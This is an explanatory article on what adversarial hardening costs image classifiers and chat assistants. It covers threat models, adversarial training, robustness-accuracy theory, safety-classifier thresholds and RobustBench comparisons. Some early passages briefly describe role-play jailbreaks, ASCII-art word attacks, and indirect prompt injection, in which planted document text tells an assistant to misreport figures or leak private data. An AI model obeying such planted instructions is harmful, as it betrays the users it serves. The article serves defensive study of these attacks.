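# What adversarial hardening costs language and vision models, and how the costs are recorded and approved

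## What adversarial hardening is and what it can cost

Adversarial hardening is any change that developers make to a machine-learning model, or to the system around it, so that it withstands inputs designed to make it fail. Such inputs include photographs with slightly altered pixels, questions worded to get past a refusal, and web pages with instructions hidden in the text. Researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2004 on the simple classifiers inside spam filters, and in 2013 on deep neural networks that recognise images, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

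Hardening a model usually has drawbacks. The model may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, refuse requests it should answer, or cost more to run. Somebody then has to decide whether the protection justifies these drawbacks, and needs measurements of both to do so.

### An image classifier and a chat assistant under attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered an image given to GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in that direction. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review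 of the field. A person sees no difference, because the shift was about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

Such a small change is enough because the network adds up many inputs. Suppose a unit sums *n* pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. If an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With thousands of pixels, this total can be large even though each pixel changes by only ε.

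A chat assistant, such as one that answers questions about company accounts, fails differently. The operator writes standing instructions (the system prompt), software fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model receives the instructions, documents and question as one run of text. A user can attack the assistant with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the limits on what the model will produce, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no such limits. An outsider can plant a line in a document that the assistant will later read, telling it to misreport the figures or pass on the user's private data. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it often harms the user. Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

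### What the attacker may do, and how to score the result

A claim that a model is robust means very little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without these assumptions, a claim of defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. Attacks are usually called white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see outputs, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between.

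For images, researchers usually express the attacker's capability as a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). An ordinary image file stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. This is an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") budget, which caps the largest change to any single number; an ℓ2 budget caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets are meant to be small enough that an image's true label never changes. With a budget above half the brightness range, an attacker could turn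 every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the labels.

A budget of this kind is convenient, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than optimising pixels. A company could harden a model at 8/255 and still face attackers who use other methods.

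Text has no comparable unit. NIST's taxonomy describes an attack that draws a forbidden word in keyboard characters. The prompt looks very different from the plain English version but means the same thing, and the chatbot answers a request that it refuses in plain English.

The basic scores are these:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test inputs that a model gets right.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a specified attack. The ideal version counts an input only if the model is right for every change within the budget.
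- Attack success rate, the usual score for language models, is the share of attack attempts that obtain the behaviour the defence should prevent.

The last of these needs to be reported with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

A worse problem with robust accuracy is that nobody can compute its true value for a network of useful size. Testers instead run the best attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, and weak attacks make that bound too generous. (Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, which is often very pessimistic.) RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. An adaptive attack, designed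 with knowledge of the particular defence it targets, is a harder test. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr's group that broke 13 published defences this way, and Croce and colleagues point out that several such defences had come with adaptive tests of their own. An image classifier's loss of clean accuracy can therefore be measured directly at release, but its gain in robust accuracy is an estimate that later attacks can only lower.

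### Where hardening can go

During training, developers can remove dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns the skill an attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content. Developers can also change the training objective, either by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests or by adversarial training.

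Defenses can work on the input, for example by rephrasing the user's prompt or marking fetched documents as separate from the operator's instructions. They can also check the model's answer before the user sees it. SmoothLLM works on both input and output by sending several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the model and combining the answers. Every question therefore requires several model runs, and the answer may be worse.

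A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block them. It produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold at which it blocks, called the operating point. A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. A developer may deliberately set it strict enough to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, known as the safety margin. Attackers can also attack the classifier itself, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

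Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit the damage. They can design the surrounding system so that one model reads untrusted email and another, with different permissions, takes actions. Providers can restrict access by capping queries, hiding some settings or verifying customers' identity, but these restrictions also hinder some legitimate users.

Hardening a model and hardening a system have different consequences, and for costs this is probably the most useful distinction to keep in mind. A change to the model sits in its weights, the numbers that training has set. It travels with every copy, it can affect every input, and nobody can switch it off for one customer. A filter leaves the weights alone. The operator can adjust it, exempt a trusted customer or withdraw it in an afternoon, but it protects nothing once somebody runs the weights without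 it. (Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain them to remove refusals, so hardening the model is no guarantee in that situation either.)

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most studied way of hardening a model. The developers attack their own network during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

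$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\ \Bigl[\ \max_{\delta\,\in\,S}\ L(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta)\ \Bigr]$$

Here *x* is a picture from the data, *y* is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ from *S*, the set of changes within the budget. The attacker solves the inner "max" by finding the permitted change that most increases the loss on this picture. The developer solves the outer "min" by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over all pictures, as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

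Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. For CIFAR-10, they altered each picture in 7 small steps that raised the loss, bringing it back within the budget of 8 whenever a step exceeded it. They then updated the weights using the altered picture as the training example. Each update therefore takes roughly eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

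The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The paper's larger network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. If the 87.3% also belongs to that larger network, as the paper implies but doesn't quite state, hardening lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points.

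Adversarial hardening does not always make a model less accurate on clean inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on a mixture of clean and attacked examples, its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. This is weak evidence that hardening would preserve accuracy on other tasks, because digits are easy to classify and the attack was weak by later standards. But it does show that a developer has to measure the effect in each case and cannot assume a loss.

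### The costs and their units

Different defences cost different things, and the losses do not come in one currency.

| Cost | Unit | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Percentage points | Clean accuracy of the hardened model minus that of the undefended baseline |
| Lost benchmark score | Points on a named test | The same test with the same settings, with and without the hardening |
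| Over-refusal rate | Percentage of harmless requests | Count refusals by the model or its filters on requests known to be harmless |
| Latency | Seconds per answer, or percentage increase | Time the same requests with the defence on and off |
| Computing cost | Multiple of ordinary training; extra model runs per request | Compare the computing bills for training and for use |
| Work sent to a weaker model | Percentage of requests, with the difference in ability between the two models | Log how often the fallback operates and test both models |
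| Uneven loss | Any unit above, for each class, language or profession | Report the worst-hit group beside the average |

Some of these costs can hide others. Fallback means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When a company introduces fallback, its over-refusal rate will drop, perhaps to nearly zero, but users whose harmless requests are blocked will still get a poorer answer than the main model would have given. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers chose. Questions about household chemicals will trigger far more refusals than questions about holiday plans, so the rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test set.

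An average can hide uneven losses. If a classifier handles ten equally common classes and loses 2 points of accuracy overall, it may have lost 2 points on each class, or 20 points on one and nothing on the rest. Vassilev and colleagues say that optimising for robustness may reduce fairness as well as accuracy. For a chat assistant, the worst-affected users might be speakers of one language, or nurses and security engineers whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

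Hardening can also increase the computation a model needs after training. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images, and a larger network takes more computation each time it runs.

### Compared with what?

Every row of the table compares a hardened model with an undefended baseline, ideally a model identical except for the hardening. Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust image classifiers almost never report this baseline. They give the hardened model's clean accuracy, say 84%, and a reader cannot tell whether hardening lowered it by 2 points or 10. A business might accept a 2-point loss in exchange for robustness but find a model that lost 10 points unusable.

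Bunzel's accuracy gap is a subtraction,

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r$$

where *a*ₘ is the clean accuracy of hardened model *m* and *r* is the accuracy of the chosen reference. A negative result is a loss. The trouble lies in choosing *r*. For the same 30 hardened ImageNet models, the average loss is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard, 9.5 points against the median one there, and 8.5 points against an ordinary model of the same architecture. All three are correct answers to different questions. The first tells a buyer what they give up by not taking the best model available, and the last comes closest to the price of the hardening itself. Even that one is only close, because Bunzel took the matched accuracies from published sources instead of training a twin for each model, and for ImageNet used the figures from an older training recipe over those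 from an improved one. A newer recipe would have raised the reference and widened the gap.

If the hardening is a filter, getting the baseline only requires switching the filter off and running the same requests again. If the hardening changes the weights, someone has to train a second model without the change. This is expensive for a large language model, and the developer may be the only party able to do it. Outsiders tend to compare one release with the previous one instead, though the two usually differ in many other ways.

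### Writing the trade down

Even with good measurements, a developer still has to choose which trade-off to accept. They can rule out any option that another beats on at least one measure and matches on the rest. The remaining options form what economists call the Pareto front, where improving on one measure means doing worse on another. Vassilev and colleagues say that in most cases no option on the front is mathematically best, and that organisations must decide what to prioritise. The NIST taxonomy deliberately does not cover how they should make that decision.

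A trade-off record states what a hardening step improved, what it made worse, and the baseline for both comparisons. It also needs to give the threat model and the attacks used to measure the claimed improvement, so that others can repeat the test and notice when a newer attack has made the result outdated.

An approval trail is the set of dated records that show who accepted the trade-off, on what evidence, with what authority and under what conditions. That person also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the defence is in place. A record of the measurements can exist without an approval trail, and vice versa. For example, a research team may publish full measurements that nobody with power over the release ever read.

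## Why robustness can cost accuracy: the theory

In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training appears to have lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. Theorists disagree about whether a loss like this is unavoidable. Some have constructed problems in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Others argue that classifying photographs is unlike those problems, and that the loss comes from too little data or poor training methods. Whoever approves a hardened model can reasonably ask for a better training method if the method causes the loss, but can only accept or reject the model if the loss is unavoidable.

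### An example where the cost is certain

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability *p* and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of *d* weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label.

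Take *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 10,000, and set η to 3/√*d*, which is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is a different matter. Averaging shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or 0.01, so the mean of 0.03 now lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that reports the sign of this average is right with probability

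$$\Pr\bigl[\mathcal{N}(\eta,\ 1/d) > 0\bigr] = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.87\%$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, which is tiny compared with each feature's noise. If the attacker moves all the weak features towards the wrong label, their mean goes from η to −η, and the classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−3), about 0.13%. The attack doesn't change the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a shift of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. In this task, hardening lowers clean accuracy by 4.87 points and raises robust accuracy from 0.13% to 95%.

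Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine both sorts of feature and do well on both scores. Tsipras and colleagues prove that it can't. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The strong-feature classifier reaches this last limit, so the bound is tight at that point.

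The proof uses two situations that no classifier can tell apart, because their inputs have exactly the same distribution. In the first, the label is +1, the strong feature correctly shows +1, and an attacker has made the weak features look like −1. In the second, there is no attack, the label is −1, and the strong feature wrongly shows +1. A classifier that answers +1 to such an input is right in the attacked case and wrong in the clean one. The strong feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%, so each percentage point of clean error on these inputs adds 19 points of robust accuracy, more than the same error would add on any other inputs.

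The theorem covers every possible classifier, so neither more data nor a larger network would avoid the trade-off. It assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, because if *p* were 1, a classifier could rely on that feature alone and lose no accuracy. It also assumes that the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class.

Whether photographs contain such features has to be tested. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very slightly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a better robust classifier for digits, let alone for photographs.

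### Separating wrong answers from fragile ones

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong, or 100% minus its clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the nearby decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Under the 20-step attack, Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7 points of natural error and 41.5 points of boundary error.

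The equation follows from the definitions and doesn't prove that a trade-off exists, since both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which they can't both be zero. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always cause an error. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is useless but more robust, since it is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

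Their training method, TRADES, gives the developer control over the balance. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

$$\text{average}\Bigl[\ L\bigl(f(x),\,y\bigr) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'} L\bigl(f(x),\,f(x')\bigr)\ \Bigr]$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's output for image *x*, *y* is the correct label and *x*′ is an altered image within the attacker's budget. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the network's answers to an ordinary image and its altered version, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ sets how much this matters.

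When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0%, a gain of about four points for each point lost. Returns diminished when they raised the weight from 1 to 5. Robust accuracy rose to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell to 81.7%, a gain of about one point for each point lost. On handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The robust figures come from one type of attack, and a stronger one could lower them. Because someone chooses this weight, the trade-off record should include its value.

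### Do photographs leave room for both?

Real classes may be far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a set of classes *r*-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. They prove that such classes have a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. If an attacker moves an input by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

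The authors then measured the distances in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differed by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) requires a gap of only twice that size, or 0.062. The other three collections also had large enough gaps, although for two of them the authors first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and attribute it to current training methods.

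The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has 10,000 weak features, any two examples would differ a lot in at least one of those features by chance. By a standard normal calculation, even the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. For a budget of 0.06, the separation test requires a difference of only 0.12, so the sample would pass easily, even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for that task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full distribution in that task is not separated, and that measurements on a sample don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the distribution behind it. For photographs, however, only samples are available to measure.

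Human vision provides a better argument that robustness need not cost accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers choose perturbation budgets so small that people don't notice the changes, so people are already both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be about as accurate as a person, which may still be a few points less accurate than the best undefended network.

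Yang and colleagues' case against the training methods is stronger. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the clean test images, so it generalised badly. They then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, to TRADES on a collection of house-number photographs. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The improvement in both scores suggests that part of the original accuracy loss was not necessary for robustness.

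### How correct extra data can make a model worse

Adversarial training can make a network generalise worse, even though the altered images carry correct labels and so give it more true information. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this can happen when data are scarce.

Their example is a linear regression with three features, where the training data determine only the third feature's weight. Like many methods with more parameters than data, the model picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the other two to zero. If the true values of those two are 1 and 0, the estimate is wrong for the first and, by luck, right for the second.

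If we now add one extra example in which the first two features are both 1 and the correct answer is 1, the two weights must add up to 1. The smallest pair that does so is ½ and ½. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squared sizes of the two features in ordinary inputs, and assume that the features are uncorrelated. The average squared error on ordinary inputs goes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, so it rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. In that case, adding a correct example makes the model less accurate, because there is too little data to determine each weight separately.

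On this account, the loss should disappear with enough data, and the extra data need no human labels. Robust self-training, a method from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label many unlabelled images. It then trains a robust model on the original and newly labelled images together. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the robust model's error on ordinary inputs is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that attacks do not increase it. The proof assumes linear regression without noise, unlimited unlabelled data, and that the permitted changes to an input never change its correct output.

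Neural networks trained on photographs meet none of these conditions exactly, and the method reduced their accuracy loss without eliminating it. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Undefended models reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the loss from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Using the 95.2% model as the baseline for both would understate the remaining loss at 3.4 points, because that model had not seen the extra images.

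Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap shrank as the training set grew, while Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few examples, and the loss appeared only as they added more. Both could be right, because Raghunathan and colleagues cite a simplified model by Min and others in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. If the attacker is strong enough to change what the correct answer is, the gap never closes. A developer who sees the gap growing on a small data set therefore can't tell from that alone whether more data would close it.

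### Theory from 2026

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most robust way to divide inputs between two classes with the way that makes the fewest clean errors, when the classifier can divide them in any way. As the budget ε shrinks, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the best clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The proof requires both classes to have continuous probability densities whose difference grows steadily on either side of the boundary.

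This result is encouraging for anyone who wants both robustness and accuracy, but it limits how far the decision boundary moves, not how many accuracy points are lost. Even a small move can affect many inputs if they lie close to the boundary. The earlier impossibility theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, so more flexible models do not escape it, although Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because the strong feature in the earlier task takes only two values and so has no continuous density.

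The paper's version for finite data also requires a number of examples on the order of (1/ε) raised to a multiple of the number of input features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 8/255 and the smallest multiple in the paper's range, 1.5, the required sample size is a number with nearly 7,000 digits. Fewer examples may be enough, but the guarantee does not cover a developer who has only 50,000 photographs.

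By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy that remains even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples in each prompt. It studies a simplified form of the architecture behind language models, which learns to classify a new point from labelled examples in its prompt. The points come from mixtures of normal distributions, which overlap, so the result agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues found but is little evidence about classes that don't overlap.

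Another possibility is that a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a theorem showing that this happens for some problems. The data contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, and an ordinary classifier can be easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm that works from averages over the data can find the robust one. If photographs were like this, Yang and colleagues would be right that a robust classifier exists, but developers would still face a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a related result about model size. A classifier that fits its training data and keeps its answers stable needs many more parameters than one that only fits the data.

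Some of the accuracy loss still seems to come from flaws in the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the attacks used in training to a tenth of their usual strength on images that a network classifies correctly but only narrowly. Clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed, so full-strength attacks on those images had been lowering clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness. They also prove that, for data from two normal distributions, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to the square root of the number of features can close the gap between ordinary and robust error.

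None of this has ended the dispute. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) still lists the trade-off as a longstanding problem. The most plausible reading is that the accuracy loss in a typical image classifier is partly avoidable and partly unavoidable. Better training and more data have removed some of it, and nobody knows how much of the rest can be removed.

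### Safety classifiers and the arithmetic of rare harm

A filter around a language model loses accuracy for a simpler reason. A safety classifier tends to give harmful exchanges higher scores than harmless ones, but in practice the scores overlap, so some exchanges will fall on the wrong side of any threshold the operator sets. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may type the same question word for word, and no classifier that sees only the text can separate them.

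How much this costs depends on how rare harm is. Take an invented product with 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and two possible operating points for the same classifier:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| False alarm rate on harmless exchanges | 0.05% | 1% |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 500 | about 10,000 |
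| Share of all blocks that are correct | about 15% | about 1% |

The stricter threshold catches eight more harmful exchanges but also blocks about 9,500 more harmless ones, or nearly 1,200 for each extra catch. Of every 100 blocks, 99 are mistakes, because even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when it applies to 999,900 harmless exchanges.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm. Annoying 9,500 users may be justified if the eight exchanges would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but it clearly isn't if the exchanges would have produced rude poems. A developer who sets a safety margin is making this judgement, whether or not anybody writes it down.

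In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, then

$$\frac{\text{harmless exchanges blocked}}{\text{harmful exchanges caught}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}}$$

The same classifier can therefore block far more harmless exchanges for each harmful one it catches in one product than in another. If 1% of the million exchanges were harmful instead of 0.01%, the stricter threshold would catch 800 more harmful exchanges and block about 9,400 more harmless ones, roughly 12 for each extra catch. A developer who publishes a filter's error rates without the share of harmful traffic leaves out the most important number for judging this tradeoff.

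Attackers make the tradeoff worse. If people learn to reword harmful requests so that they score lower, the stricter threshold may catch only 60 of the 100 instead of 98, while still blocking the same 10,000 harmless exchanges. The operator can tighten the threshold again, but that would block even more harmless exchanges.

The 9,500 false blocks result from moving this classifier's threshold. A better classifier could reduce the overlap and catch 98% with fewer false blocks. The operator could also add information that the text lacks, for example by checking that a customer works in a hospital. Similarly, in the argument over images, part of the accuracy loss came from the method and part may come from the task.

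### From a theorem to a product

Theory can show that a cost is possible or avoidable under stated conditions, but it helps much less in deciding whether a real product meets those conditions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes this point about a family of theorems that prove adversarial examples inevitable when the data spread widely through a high-dimensional space. Those theorems don't apply if real images occupy small regions of the space, but a robust classifier still might not exist, because the regions of different classes could lie too close together. The paper calls theory alone "inconclusive" in that case.

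Theory alone also cannot give the size of the loss in a real system. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, the 4.87-point loss followed directly from *p* and η, which they chose. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for photographs, and it isn't clear what they would be for a chat assistant. The filter calculation is more practical because an operator can estimate its inputs, but it still needs measured error rates and a measured share of harmful traffic. A developer who tells an approver that a 10-point loss is "the known trade-off" has therefore not justified its size. The developer would need to compare the model with an undefended baseline and provide figures for the losses under the available alternatives.

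## Experiments on image classifiers

The best measurements of hardening's drawbacks come from image classifiers, because researchers have published hundreds of hardened ones and tested many of them with the same attacks. A hardened classifier typically loses between 4 and 22 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images compared with an ordinary network of the same design, depending on the dataset, the network and the strength of the attack. Comparisons with the best undefended model available give larger losses, averaging up to 30 points.

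### 186 hardened models

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with that of several undefended baselines. RobustBench divides the models into four tracks, each with its own image collection and attack budget. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack, and the gaps are averages in percentage points.

| Track | Hardened models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
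|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The best undefended model is the top entry for that collection on Papers with Code, a public list of published results. For the architecture comparison, Bunzel used a related design as a proxy when nobody had published the same design's ordinary accuracy. The last column excludes these proxies.

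The accuracy lost to hardening varies a lot between image collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best undefended model reaches 99.5% accuracy and the average hardened model reaches 87.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures are 96.1% and 66.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a loss measured on ten easy classes will hold for a hundred harder ones.

The most robust models on the leaderboard often lose less clean accuracy than the others. In the main CIFAR-10 track, the ten most robust models average 5.9 points below the best undefended model, compared with 12.0 points for the whole track. This is consistent with the trade-off, because the models differ in size, training data and method, and a better method can improve both scores. Although the leaderboard is good evidence of progress between methods, it is a poor guide to how much clean accuracy a developer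 would lose by hardening a model more strongly with the same method.

Hardened ImageNet models published in 2019 were on average 25.0 points behind the best undefended model of their year, and those published in 2024 were 13.7 points behind. Some of the improvement probably comes from newer architectures, which would have made an undefended classifier more accurate too.

### One model with three different costs

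The most robust model in the ℓ2 track uses MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. It has a clean accuracy of 95.5% and a robust accuracy of 87.3%. Its clean accuracy is 4.0 points below that of the best undefended model and 3.4 points below that of the median undefended model, but 0.2 points above that of its architecture baseline. A company that reported only the baseline comparison could claim that hardening did not reduce clean accuracy.

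That last baseline is a proxy, however. The hardened model is a WideResNet-70-16, and Bunzel compared it with a WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer layers that are half as wide. An undefended WideResNet-70-16 would probably be more accurate than the proxy, and compared with it, the hardened model could show a loss instead of the small gain.

Reported baseline accuracy can vary even when the baseline has the same architecture as the hardened model. Bunzel reports 96.0% on CIFAR-10 for an undefended WideResNet-28-10, while an early edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists one at 94.8%. A hardened model with that architecture and 89.5% clean accuracy has therefore lost 6.5 points against the first baseline or 5.3 against the second. A trade-off record needs to include the source of the baseline's accuracy as well as the network used.

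### Problems with the comparison

Of Bunzel's 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies, and at least one of the CIFAR-100 proxies looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, and Bunzel reports a loss of 20.2 points against its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel gives for that network on CIFAR-10. If other CIFAR-100 models share this baseline, the average loss of 17.5 points is too high. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is safer, though it is based on only ten models.

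The compared models also differed in training data and recipes. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track used extra training data, which raises clean accuracy, so comparing them with an ordinary network trained on the standard data understates the accuracy lost to hardening. Bunzel tried to filter out undefended models trained on extra data, but the filter seems unreliable because the best ImageNet accuracy stays at 91.0% after filtering, and that score belongs to CoCa, a general-purpose model trained on images and text.

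Some figure captions contradict the tables. In one caption, Bunzel writes that no hardened CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.5%. Another gives the clean accuracy of hardened CIFAR-100 models as 79% to 95%, although the track's most robust model reaches only 75.1%. The tables are probably right, because they agree with the text and with each other far better than the captions do.

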